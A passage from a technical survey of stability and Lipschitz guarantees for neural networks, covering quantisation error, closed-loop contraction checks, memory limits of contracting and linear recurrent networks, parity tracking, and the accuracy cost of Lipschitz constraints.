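With 8 bits, the internal values moved closer to those of the full-precision network over successive steps, but with 4 bits and a single scale they stayed far away. A single scale has to fit the largest value in the layer. If that value is 7 and the levels are whole numbers, 0.3 becomes 0, and so does every other small value in the layer. Using a separate scale for each small block of values limits this loss to the block that contains the large value.

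Ingolfsson and colleagues argue that the direction of the error matters as much as its size. When the update is nearly linear with derivative J, an error with mean μ shifts the state by about (I − J)⁻¹μ, whereas errors that average zero tend to cancel. Adding random noise or averaging several runs didn't fix the 4-bit network, which fits this explanation. The explanation also implies that the √n rule for rounding is unsafe here, because the rule assumes that errors have no consistent direction.

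Their theory gives the same limit of ε/(1 − L) as above, provided that the quantised update still contracts. They inferred the contraction from the shrinking distances but did not verify it. A quantiser's output jumps between levels, so it has no Lipschitz constant, and their argument uses a smoothed version of its slope. For a network with a proof, it is safer to compute L for the deployed weights and treat all rounding of internal values as the error ε.

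### Solver tolerance

A program that solves for a fixed point stops when the state barely changes. For a contraction T with rate ρ, the remaining error satisfies

‖z − z*‖ ≤ ‖T(z) − z‖/(1 − ρ).

*Proof.* The distance from z to z* is at most ‖z − T(z)‖ + ‖T(z) − z*‖, and the second term is at most ρ‖z − z*‖.

At ρ = 0.982, a last change of 0.0001 guarantees only that the state is within 0.0056 of the fixed point. The guarantee is weaker for Khilar's averaged solver, which moves only a fraction α of the way to T(z) and measures that shorter move. With α = 0.5, the error bound doubles to 0.011. The calculation requires a proved upper bound for ρ, while 0.982 is only a measured lower bound. It also assumes that the map is a contraction, so it doesn't apply to solvers that converge for other reasons.

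Khilar's program also finds the training gradient by iteration. That gradient had a relative error of 0.17% when compared with one computed by differentiating through 400 solver steps. This comparison is worth repeating on the trained weights, where convergence is slowest.

### The system around the network

A network with a flawless guarantee can still destabilise whatever it controls. Take a plant that halves its state at each step and adds the control input:

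x ← 0.5x + u.

The system x ← 0.5x + u is a contraction without control. The controller u = −2 tanh(x) is a bounded network with no state of its own, and its output stays between −2 and 2. Connecting them gives x ← 0.5x − 2 tanh(x). From x = 0.1, the state goes to −0.15, 0.22, −0.33, 0.47 and −0.64, and eventually alternates between about 1.03 and −1.03.

The cause is the slope at 0, which is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. For a controller −k tanh(x) with k ≥ 0, the slope of the loop lies between 0.5 − k and 0.5, so the loop contracts exactly when k < 1.5. The Lipschitz constants of the plant (0.5) and the controller (k) are enough to prove contraction only when k < 0.5, so separate guarantees for the two are enough only when the feedback is weak.

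If the plant is unstable, a bounded controller may work only near the target. In x ← 1.2x − tanh(x), the slope at 0 is 0.2, so states near 0 converge to it. But when |x| is above about 5, the controller's output is too small to offset the plant's growth, and the state grows without limit. The starting states that lead to the target form its *region of attraction*, here roughly the interval from −5 to 5.

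Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025), in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, estimate regions of attraction for plants whose states stay non-negative. They first bound the controller's output on some set of states. A trajectory may leave that set before it settles, so they look for a smaller set, bounded by a level of a Lyapunov function, that no trajectory leaves, to use as their estimate. Their algorithm tests only sampled points on the edge of this smaller set, so a complete proof also has to cover the points between them.

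### Covering every state by partitioning

*Interval arithmetic* calculates with lower and upper limits instead of single numbers, so one calculation covers every point in a region. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) uses it to check that a plant and its controller contract together. The system follows dx/dt = f(x) + Bu(x), where the network u is the controller. A second network supplies a positive definite matrix M(x), which defines distance near x. Contraction requires that a symmetric matrix 𝒜(x), built from M and the slopes of f and u, have no positive eigenvalue anywhere in a chosen box.

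Infinitely many states are too many to test one by one, so Davydov replaces them with a single matrix per box:

1. Push the box's limits through both networks, layer by layer, to get limits on their outputs and slopes.
2. Combine these into limits on each entry of 𝒜(x).
3. Build a matrix G from the upper limits on the diagonal and the largest possible absolute values elsewhere.
4. Accept the box if the largest eigenvalue of G is at most 0.

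*Proof.* For every vector v and every x in the box, vᵀ𝒜(x)v ≤ |v|ᵀG|v| ≤ 0, where |v| contains the absolute values of v.

The test can reject a system that contracts, partly because G drops the signs of off-diagonal entries. For example, the 3 × 3 matrix with −1 on the diagonal and −0.8 elsewhere has a largest eigenvalue of −0.2, but changing each −0.8 to 0.8 raises it to 0.6.

Interval bounds lose more precision when the intervals are wide, and partitioning the intervals reduces the loss. Take the plant dx/dt = 2 tanh(x) + u with the controller u = −2.5 tanh(x). The slope of the combined system is −0.5(1 − tanh²x), which is always negative. On [−1, 1], interval arithmetic finds that the plant's slope is at most 2 and the controller's is at most −1.05, so the upper bound on their sum is 0.95. This bound is too high because, as in the CFN's condition, the two maxima occur at different states.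 Cutting the interval into 14 equal pieces makes the upper bound negative on every piece, which proves contraction. With 12 pieces, the bound is still positive on the two outermost pieces.

The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables. Dividing the range of each of six variables into 14 intervals gives 7.5 million pieces. Davydov therefore builds the test into training, so that the controller and M adapt to it, and demonstrates the method on an inverted pendulum.

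Three details need checking in any such result. An eigenvalue limit of exactly 0 proves only that distances don't grow. To prove that they shrink at a positive rate c, 2cM(x) must be added to 𝒜(x) before the limit is applied. The proof covers trajectories only while they stay in the region, so it also needs an invariant set. Finally, it applies to the plant's equations, which may differ from the real machine.

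### Accuracy and unfamiliar inputs

None of these steps tests whether the network's answers are right. A bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sequence in both directions, has no stability guarantee here, but it beat Khilar's network on all three real tasks on clean data. It scored 0.906 against 0.702 on bracket distance, 0.366 against 0.167 on nesting depth, and 0.660 against 0.558 on missing characters. The LSTM had about three times as many weights but trained roughly 14 times faster.

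Khilar then replaced random characters in the bracket test. The table gives R² for different shares of replaced characters.

| Network | None | 5% | 15% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.918 | −0.301 | −1.789 | −2.976 |
| Countercurrent, 24 steps | 0.707 | 0.456 | 0.130 | −0.224 |
| Countercurrent, 96 steps | 0.664 | 0.463 | 0.196 | −0.113 |
| Cellular automaton, 24 steps | 0.697 | 0.511 | 0.194 | −0.100 |
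| Cellular automaton, 96 steps | −44.4 | −43.6 | −41.3 | −37.5 |

The LSTM's score collapsed when only 5% of the characters were wrong, while the countercurrent network kept most of its score. The stability theorem may not be the reason, since the cellular automaton has no such theorem and after 24 steps did better than the countercurrent network on all the corrupted texts. The leak does let the countercurrent network run longer without diverging, and the extra steps helped once the text contained errors. Even so, its results after 96 steps only roughly matched the automaton's after 24.

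The ranking reversed on a different kind of unfamiliar input. When Khilar trained the networks on Python and tested them on JavaScript and C, the LSTM kept 86.9% of its R², the automaton 53.1% and the countercurrent network 49.3%. A bounded state limits how large the internal values can get on an unfamiliar input, but this has little to do with whether what the network learned carries over to that input.

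### What each guarantee covers

The table assumes exact arithmetic and a network that has passed the checks above.

| Guarantee | Covers | Leaves open | Accuracy | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded output layer | Output stays in its interval | How any internal state behaves | Errors as large as the interval are possible | Output still stays in the interval |
| Invariant set or ball | Size of the state | Settling; effect of the starting state | Not covered | Still bounded, but the limit may grow with the input |
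| ISS | Size of the state, given the size of inputs and biases | Settling under a constant input; effect of the starting state | Not covered | Larger inputs give a weaker bound |
| Contraction or incremental ISS | Copies under the same input merge | Whether they merge fast enough to be useful | Copies can merge on a wrong value | Covered only within the input range of the proof |
| Unique fixed point | One settled state per input | Whether the solver in use finds it | The fixed point can give a wrong answer | One settled state, right or wrong |
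| Falling energy | State comes to rest | Which fixed point it reaches | The state can settle on an unwanted memory | The state still comes to rest somewhere |
| Training convergence | Weights, loss or gradient settle | How the state behaves | At best, a low loss on the training data | Not covered |
| Robustness certificate | Class stays the same within a radius of one input | Everything outside that radius | The class can be wrong throughout | Each new input needs its own check |
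| Closed-loop contraction in a region | Plant and controller together, while they stay in the region | Errors in the plant's equations | The loop can settle away from its target | Not covered outside the region |

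## What a stable bounded network cannot represent

A network can pass every check in the last section and still be unable to do its task. Contraction erases early inputs just as it erases a wrong starting state, so the network can fail when the right answer depends on something that happened long ago.

### How fast the past fades

If two copies of a contracting network run on sequences that differ only in their first input, their states are some distance D apart after that input. Both copies then receive the same inputs, so k more steps shrink the distance to at most ρᵏD.

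At ρ = 0.9, at most 0.003% of the difference is left after 100 steps. Keeping 10% of it after 1,000 steps requires a ρ of at least 0.1^(1/1000), or about 0.9977. For any ρ below 1, the difference shrinks toward zero, so the network can't hold even one bit indefinitely. The same is true under incremental ISS.

These percentages apply in the norm in which the network contracts. In the ordinary norm, the bound has an extra factor κ, which can be large. For example, a *shift register* is a row of K cells in which each new input enters the first cell and every older value moves one cell along. It keeps each input at full strength for K steps and then drops it. If the norm weights cell i by ρⁱ, every shift shrinks the distance between two states by a factor of ρ, so the register is a contraction. A contracting network can therefore have a perfect memory of any fixed length, but not an unlimited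 one.

In exact arithmetic, the update x ← (x + 2u)/3, with inputs u of 0 or 1, shrinks the difference between two input histories but never erases it, because the base-3 digits of x record every input. But to recover an input from k steps ago, the readout has to distinguish states that differ by about 3⁻ᵏ. Single precision holds only about 15 such digits, and any noise in the state erases the smallest ones. If the readout has Lipschitz constant ℓ, its outputs for the two histories differ by at most ℓρᵏD.

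Depth lengthens the memory but does not remove its limit. Suppose each unit in a chain of ten keeps 0.9 of its own value and adds 0.1 times the value of the unit below. If the chain receives a single input of 1, the top unit holds about 0.014 of it 81 steps later, roughly 700 times as much as a single unit would. After 1,000 steps, less than 10⁻³⁰ is left.

A network with bounded values can still store a bit. The tanh unit with w = 2 stays between −1 and 1, and it keeps its sign forever because it has two stable fixed points. Input-to-state stability (ISS) alone also allows a stored bit, as long as an input or bias sustains it, as in the chaos-free network (CFN) with two rest states.

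### A finite window is enough

Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, prove that a feed-forward network which sees only the last k inputs can replace a contracting recurrent network. Their replacement starts from a zero state k steps ago and applies the same update to the inputs since then. Suppose the update contracts at rate ρ and has Lipschitz constant L in the input, and no input is larger than B. The two states then differ by at most ε if

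k ≥ log(LB/((1 − ρ)ε)) / log(1/ρ).

*Proof.* If the network has no biases and starts at zero, its state never exceeds LB/(1 − ρ), by the same geometric series as in the ISS bounds. Starting the replacement from zero therefore introduces an error of at most LB/(1 − ρ), and the next k steps multiply this error by at most ρᵏ.

For LB = 1 and ε = 0.01, the window depends on ρ as follows.

| ρ | Inputs needed |
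|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 11,508 |

A bounded activation can shorten the window because it limits the starting error. For a single tanh unit, whose state never exceeds 1, 459 inputs are enough at ρ = 0.99. The replacement network is still very deep because it has one copy of the update per input, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to compute the same thing with less computation.

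Miller and Hardt also prove a version of this result for training. If both networks start from the same weights and take N steps of projected gradient descent, their predictions end up within ε of each other, provided the window grows in proportion to log N. The constants in that window grow quickly as ρ approaches 1. The proof requires step sizes that shrink like 1/j at step j, and Miller and Hardt give examples of contracting networks that violate the bound when the steps are larger.

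The theorem helps explain why a contracting network and an unrestricted one might do equally well on a task. As Miller and Hardt point out, either the task doesn't need long memory or the unrestricted network doesn't have it. Adding layers to the contracting network lengthens the window but keeps it finite. A network with several fixed points doesn't have this limit, but it isn't a contraction. The w = 2 unit, for example, can hold a sign it received before the window began, however long the window is.

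### What contracting networks can approximate

Many real systems also have *fading memory*, which means that for every ε > 0 there is some K such that changing inputs more than K steps old changes the output by less than ε. The water level in a leaking tank has this property, but a counter doesn't.

Suppose a system has fading memory, its inputs lie in [−1, 1], its rules don't change over time, and its output depends continuously on recent inputs. For any positive error tolerance, some contracting network with its state in [−1, 1] and a feed-forward readout stays within that tolerance of the system's output at all times.

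*Proof.* For the given ε, we can choose K so that replacing all inputs older than the last K by zero changes the output by less than ε. The output is then a continuous function of the last K inputs. The shift register holds these inputs, and by the universal approximation theorem some feed-forward readout computes the function to within ε.

Within this class of systems, requiring contraction does not in principle limit what a network can represent, though the network may need to be larger. The theorem doesn't bound how large or steep the readout must be, and training may not find a suitable one.

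*Echo-state networks* keep their random recurrent weights fixed and train only the readout, which takes less computation. They rely on the starting state's effect fading over time. Grigoryeva and Ortega, and later Gonon and colleagues, studied how well recurrent networks approximate systems with fading memory.

*Upper Approximation Bounds for Neural Oscillators* (Huang, Zuev and colleagues, 2025) examines how network size affects approximation error in a related design. The design is a second-order differential equation, like that of a mass on a spring, whose right-hand side is a small neural network. A feed-forward network then converts the equation's solution into the output. When the target is an incrementally stable second-order system, the error falls polynomially as the two networks get wider.

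Such a result is plausible because the target's stability prevents small errors from building up. In discrete time, the earlier bound on rounding errors also applies here, so a network whose update is off by at most δ per step stays within δ/(1 − ρ) of a target that contracts at rate ρ.

### Storing a bit and learning to store it

A network that must store a bit needs at least two regions that its state won't leave without input. *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) shows that this makes training hard. The paper's criteria are that a network should store information for any length of time, resist irrelevant inputs, and learn to do so in reasonable time.

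Their example is the tanh unit with an added input, x(k+1) = tanh(wx(k) + u(k)). For w > 1 it has two stable rest states, and its sign stores one bit. Inputs can't flip the sign as long as they stay below

h* = √(w(w − 1)) − artanh √(1 − 1/w).

At a constant opposing input of this size, the rest state on the original side is about to disappear. A larger w raises h* and makes the memory more robust, but it also reduces the slope of the update at the rest state. Training multiplies the slopes of all the steps between an early input and a late error. The table gives that product for a unit that stays at its rest state for 20 steps.

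| w | Rest states | h* | Slope at rest | Product over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | ±0.37 | 0.007 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| 1.25 | ±0.71 | 0.078 | 0.62 | 0.00007 |
| 2 | ±0.957 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

At w = 2, almost no error signal gets back to the input that set the bit. At w = 1.05, some does, but a steady input of 0.01 is enough to erase the bit.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, in general, the state can resist noise only if it stays where the update's derivative is below 1 in size, near a stable fixed point or cycle. Outside that region, small disturbances can grow until they push the state over to the wrong memory. But the product of derivatives decays exponentially within the region, and the gradient for a weight is a sum over all earlier steps, so recent steps dominate the gradient and training learns the short-term patterns.

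They tested this on their single unit by using gradient descent to train the weight and the first three inputs. The other 17 inputs were noise, and the final state had to reach 0.8 or −0.8. Over 18 runs per setting, training rarely converged when the noise was strong or the starting weight was small. In another experiment, they trained only the inputs, and success became extremely rare as they made the sequences longer.

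Having several fixed points thus solves the storage problem but not the training problem. In any network that stores bits this way, contraction near each fixed point shrinks the error signal as it passes back through the steps. An update without contraction, such as x ← x + u, has slope 1 at every step and passes back the whole error signal, but it also adds up all the noise. Independent disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step reach a combined standard deviation of 1 after 100 steps.

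One partial remedy is to update some units less often. El Hihi and Bengio's *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies* compared networks with one to six time scales on sequences of 10 to 100 steps and found that more time scales clearly helped. In a unit that updates every ten steps, the signal is multiplied by ten factors over 100 steps instead of 100. At a slope of 0.62, the product of ten factors is 0.008, compared with about 10⁻²¹ for 100. The signal still vanishes, but takes ten times as many steps to do so.

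The trade-off limits what a network can learn from gradients on long sequences, but it doesn't prevent learning on short ones. A unit that has learned to hold a sign for 20 steps may already be able to hold it for 20,000, because the fixed points don't depend on sequence length.

### Parity and the sign of the transition

The *parity* of a sequence of bits is 1 if the sequence contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Computing it takes only one bit of memory, but that bit has to flip with every 1, so changing the first input changes every later answer. A contracting network with a readout of limited slope therefore fails to compute parity once the sequence is long enough.

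Linear recurrent layers can fail at parity for another reason. Their update is

h(k) = A(u(k)) h(k−1) + B(u(k)),

where the input may determine A and B in any way, but the old state enters only linearly. A nonlinear readout follows. Language models such as Mamba and DeltaNet use layers of this kind because a computer can process all positions of a training text in parallel. In their original forms, the eigenvalues of A lie in [0, 1].

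In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) prove that a finite-precision linear RNN with a fixed number of layers can compute parity at all input lengths only if at least one layer's state-transition matrix has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. They extend a theorem that Sarrof and colleagues had proved for diagonal matrices.

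To sketch the proof for a state h that is a single number, suppose every input is 1, so the update is always h ← ah + b. If a is between 0 and 1, h moves steadily towards a limit, and after enough steps rounding makes it constant. If a = 1, h stays constant or grows until it exceeds the available precision. The parity keeps alternating, so no readout can recover it from h. A second layer eventually receives constant inputs and has the same problem.

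With a negative value, a single number is enough:

- input 0: h ← h
- input 1: h ← 1 − h.

Starting from h = 0, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 give the states 1, 1, 0, 1. Each state is the parity of the inputs so far. The value of a is −1 for input 1 and 1 for input 0.

To compute parity, a must be able to take negative values and must depend on the input. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) adds that the same layer must have both properties. If a is instead fixed at −1 and each input of 1 adds 1 to the state, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 produce the states 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, and the state keeps growing in magnitude as the pattern continues.

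Grazzi and colleagues made the flip possible by extending the eigenvalue range to [−1, 1], which takes one small change to the formula and no extra computation. They trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 40 to 256. The table gives the best score from three runs, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Network | Range | Parity | Arithmetic modulo a number |
|---|---|---|---|
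| Mamba | [0, 1] | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | [0, 1] | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.971 |

Grazzi and colleagues prove that the second task, counting modulo 3, requires a product of transition matrices that has a non-real eigenvalue, as a rotation by 120 degrees does. Mamba's matrices are diagonal with real entries, so their products have only real eigenvalues, and adding layers doesn't change this. DeltaNet's matrices can act as reflections, and two reflections in a row make a rotation. With enough layers and enough reflections per step, such networks can recognise any language that a finite-state machine can, though the construction may need exponentially many layers.

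Making the multiplier negative doesn't prevent contraction. If training sets it to −0.99 instead of −1, each 1 in the input shrinks the gap between the two states by 1%, so the gap halves after 69 ones. The new range still allows the update h ← h + 1, so it doesn't bound the state either.

### Errors that a linear layer cannot correct

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) argue in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that representing the right transitions isn't enough to track state. In the two-state construction, suppose rounding turns a state of 0 into 0.1. Each further input of 1 then flips the state between 0.1 and 0.9, so the error never shrinks.

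They prove that this happens in every exact linear solution. A sequence of inputs that should leave every stored state unchanged, such as two ones in the parity task, acts on the network's state as some map h ← Ah + b.

*Proof.* If c and c′ represent two different stored states, both are fixed points of the map. Subtracting gives A(c − c′) = c − c′. So A leaves the difference between any two stored states unchanged, and it also leaves unchanged any error in that direction.

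Trained networks also make a small new error at every step. If the stored states are 1 apart and these errors average 0.001 in the same direction, the errors add up to half that distance after 500 steps.

A nonlinear update can correct such errors. For example, two units from the first section can be combined so that the state updates by x ← tanh(2x) on input 0 and x ← tanh(−2x) on input 1. Starting near 0.957, the state keeps its sign on a 0 and flips it on a 1, and each step shrinks a small error about sixfold. Because the state has two places where it can settle, this unit tracks parity forever even though it is bounded, so bounded values don't cause the limit.

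Chung and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 inputs and recorded the longest test length, up to 1,000, at which accuracy was at least 90%. The results are for one-layer networks, with the best settings and the best of three random starts.

| Network | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | Permutations of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | failed to train | failed to train | failed to train |
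| Mamba with negative values | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Gated DeltaProduct (several reflections per step) | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Dense matrix, gated by the input only | 1,000 | 300 | 500 |
| tanh network | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first four networks are linear in the state. Parity is an easy test for them because an uncorrected error only changes sign and may stay small enough for the readout to remain correct. Adding a second layer sometimes helped. With two layers, the input-gated network reached 1,000 on permutations, but other networks got worse.

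The tanh network's results also qualify the trade-off that Bengio and colleagues described, because the network learned from at most 60 steps and then kept the right state for 1,000.

Not every nonlinearity corrects errors. On the permutations, ReLU and tanh both reached 1,000, but normalising the whole state vector or projecting it onto a sphere failed. So a designer who bounds the state by normalisation can't assume the network will correct its errors.

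Chung and colleagues tested only small finite groups and reported the best of three starts, which doesn't show how reliably training succeeds. Their error measure predicted failure well. For linear networks on the permutation task, they measured the time at which the spread around each stored state first reached half the gap between states. That time correlated at 0.87 with the length at which accuracy collapsed, with both on a log scale.

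### A state of fixed size

One limit does come from bounded values combined with finite precision. A state that occupies b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ histories, so the network can't reproduce an arbitrary string longer than b bits after reading it. Negative transition values don't raise this limit, and neither do extra fixed points, since each one uses up some of the same 2ᵇ states. Adding layers increases b only in proportion to the number of layers.

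Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, designed around this limit. They trained a language model with seven billion parameters in which three out of four layers are linear recurrent layers that allow negative values, and the fourth is an attention layer, which keeps a record of all earlier words and can look them up. They added attention because recurrent networks with a fixed-size state struggle to copy and recall text. One recurrent layer stores about 550,000 numbers, or 8.8 million bits at 16 bits each. A full attention layer's record grows with the text, and after 32,000 words or word pieces it can take up 485 times as much space.

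Each recurrent layer in this model also multiplies its old state by a factor below 1, so its memory fades and it cannot perform an exact flip. Depending on training, the factor may be close enough to 1 that this doesn't matter over the length of a text.

### Classifiers with a limited Lipschitz constant

Limiting how fast a network's output can change with its input rules out surprisingly little for classification. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove that *1-Lipschitz* networks, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, can separate any two classes that lie a positive distance apart.

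*Construction.* Let P and N be the two classes, at least ε apart, and let d(x, P) be the distance from x to the nearest point of P. Define

f(x) = ½[d(x, N) − d(x, P)].

Moving x by some distance changes each of the two terms by at most that distance, so f is 1-Lipschitz. It is at least ε/2 on P and at most −ε/2 on N, so its sign gives the class.

Only the steepness of f is limited, so the boundary between the classes can be as jagged as we like. Some 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region, including f. Béthune and colleagues use *GroupSort* activations, which sort values in pairs instead of squashing them. To show how flexible these networks are, they trained one on CIFAR-100 with random labels until it fitted 99.96% of the labels.

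The margins remain limited. If two points from different classes are 0.01 apart, f can differ by at most 0.01 between them, so when both are classified correctly, at least one has a score with an absolute value of at most 0.005. That absolute value is also the point's certified robustness radius. At a correct score of 0.005 the log loss is 0.691, while an untrained network that outputs 0 everywhere has a loss of 0.693. The classifier could therefore be right on every example and still have almost the same loss as an untrained network.

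Béthune and colleagues therefore multiply the score by a constant before computing the loss. With a factor of 1,000, the same correct answer has a loss of 0.007. They argue that an unsuitable factor, not a lack of expressiveness, explains part of the poor accuracy others reported for these networks. Rescaling doesn't enlarge the certified radius, because it raises the Lipschitz constant by the same factor.

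A 1-Lipschitz constraint limits what a network can represent in regression, where the size of the output matters. No 1-Lipschitz function can match 2x on [0, 1]. It can rise by at most 1 while the target rises by 2, so the error must be at least 0.5 somewhere. Adding more 1-Lipschitz layers doesn't help, because stacking them gives another 1-Lipschitz function. Multiplying the output by 2 removes the error but raises the Lipschitz constant to 2.

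## How much accuracy the constraints cost

Even if a constrained network can represent a task in principle, training may not find weights that do it well. To measure how much a constraint reduces accuracy, we have to train networks with and without it and compare their scores. The comparison is fair only if both networks get the same data, number of parameters, tuning and compute.

The choice of baseline alone can determine whether a constraint seems to make training more or less efficient. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained a constrained language model on 2.8 billion tokens (words or word pieces). It reached the same loss as two unconstrained models on the same benchmark, one trained on 0.7 billion tokens and the other on 8.9 billion. The constrained model therefore needed four times as many tokens as the first baseline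 but about a third as many as the second. The first comparison is fairer, because the constrained model started from that baseline's carefully tuned training setup.

The baseline's stability also matters. If the unconstrained network is contracting anyway, equal scores show only that the constraint made no difference on that task.

### Recurrent networks on text and music

In 2018, Miller and Hardt compared stable and unconstrained recurrent networks on four tasks: predicting the next notes in Bach chorales, labelling the words of airline queries, and predicting the next word or the next character of a text. They tuned the training settings for the unconstrained networks, then trained the stable ones with the same settings, moving the weights back into a stable set after every step. They did this by capping the singular values of W below 1 for the plain network, h ← tanh(Wh + Ux), and by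 rescaling the rows of the weight matrices for the LSTM.

| Task and measure | Plain, free | Plain, stable | LSTM, free | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chorales, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Airline queries, F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Next word, perplexity (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Next character, bits (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

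A perplexity of 95.7 means the network was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 95.7 equally likely words. Enforcing stability barely hurt the plain network's performance on any task, but it hurt the LSTM's a lot on text. With characters, the LSTM lost its whole advantage over the plain network once both were made stable.

The LSTM's conditions are very strict. If the forget gate can reach 0.9, the row sums of the matrix that feeds the state into the candidate can't exceed 0.025, and those of the forget gate's matrix must stay below 0.01. The previous state then has almost no influence on what the network stores or forgets next. The settings suited the unconstrained networks better, so retuning might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

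Miller and Hardt call the gap illusory. They searched for pairs of states that stay apart when the unconstrained LSTM reads real text, and even the worst pairs they found had moved closer together after about 80 characters or 100 words. The starting state therefore seems to lose its influence in the unconstrained LSTM too, although the search could have missed the worst pair. This suggests that the loss came from the strict conditions rather than from stability itself. But the gap remains for anyone who needs a proof, because no provably stable LSTM in this comparison reached 1.4 bits.

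In later comparisons, the loss of accuracy also depends on the task. The stability penalty took almost no accuracy from Bonassi and colleagues' GRU on the four-tank task, but Khilar's network did much worse on the bracket task when it was constrained to be contracting.

### Image classifiers with a Lipschitz constant of 1

The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, this bound is usually far too high. Suppose one linear layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. For ten such pairs, the product is about a million.

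Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every vector, so the product of their Lipschitz constants stays at 1 and is a tight bound for the linear layers. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built image classifiers from orthogonal matrices, shifts that move values to neighbouring positions, and an activation that takes the absolute value of some entries. Each of these components has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

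*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* counts only the correctly classified images that also have a robustness certificate for a given radius.

| Data and model size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 36/255 |
| CIFAR-10 plus generated images, 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 36/255 |
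| Same network | 92.7% | 55.8% | 108/255 |
| ImageNet, 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 36/255 |
| ImageNet, 2 billion, trained for a larger radius | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. A radius of 36/255 allows one number to change by 36 levels, or all of the numbers to change by about 0.65 of a level each.

Hu and colleagues' main results compare LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz networks, so they don't measure how much the constraint reduces accuracy. Ordinary classifiers passed 95% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on ImageNet years ago. The gap between LipNeXt and ordinary classifiers is therefore probably small on CIFAR-10 and large on ImageNet, but those classifiers were trained with other methods, and they too might have been more accurate with generated images.

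Hu and colleagues trained the two ImageNet networks with different settings, but both have the same architecture and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Training for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. As the last section showed, a 1-Lipschitz network can certify a large radius only where the classes are far apart.

Some designs give up even more clean accuracy for certified accuracy. AOL, an older network in the comparison, reached only 71.6% on clean CIFAR-10 images when trained without generated data, but its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 was 49.0%, compared with 43.3% for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt. A single accuracy score is therefore not enough to judge which constrained network is better.

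### When a loose bound removes the nonlinearity

A bound that is too loose can make a network useless. *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network* (Juston, Norris and colleagues, 2025) writes the Lipschitz condition for a deep residual block as a matrix inequality and enforces it with the Gershgorin circle theorem, which bounds eigenvalues by row sums. For a symmetric matrix, the theorem guarantees that no eigenvalue is positive if, in every row, the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries is at most zero.

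To see how strict this test is, take

M = [[−1, 2], [2, −4]].

The matrix [[−1, 2], [2, −4]] has eigenvalues 0 and −5, so it satisfies the inequality. It fails the test because the off-diagonal entry in the first row, 2, is larger than the magnitude of the diagonal entry, 1. To pass, the off-diagonal entries have to shrink to 1. In Juston and colleagues' matrix, the off-diagonal entries include the weights of the nonlinear layers, so passing the test requires shrinking the weights that make the network expressive.

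The error builds up over several layers. The program computes a set of multipliers backwards from the last layer, and the limit on the first layer's weights is inversely proportional to them. In the experiments, the multipliers became so large that the first layer's weights nearly vanished.

Juston and colleagues tried to fit a network to y = ½ sin(x) between −2π and 2π. Its steepest slope is ½, so a network with a suitable Lipschitz limit can approximate it. Their network produced a straight line with every optimiser, activation, network size and learning rate they used. Even the best straight line leaves about 85% of the target's variance unexplained.

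A network constrained by matrix inequalities can avoid this collapse. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) enforces them less restrictively and reports 97.1% accuracy on MNIST with a certified Lipschitz constant of 9.8. Its task and network differ from those in the sine example, so the results aren't directly comparable. The sine example still shows that enforcing a valid guarantee can remove nearly all of a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to the guaranteed property.

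### Transformers with an enforced constant

The *transformer* is the attention-based architecture behind most language models. Its usual form has no global Lipschitz constant, because attention can amplify a change in the input by an amount that grows with the size of the values it compares.

Newhouse and colleagues changed the architecture so that they could calculate a bound. They scaled attention down, removed the normalisation layers, and replaced the residual connection x + F(x) with a weighted average,

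((N − 1)/N) x + (1/N) F(x),

where N is the number of layers. If F has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so does this average, whereas the bound for x + F(x) doubles at every layer. After each training step, the program also limited the norm of every weight matrix to a fixed cap.

They trained models with 145 million parameters on text from the web. Accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly.

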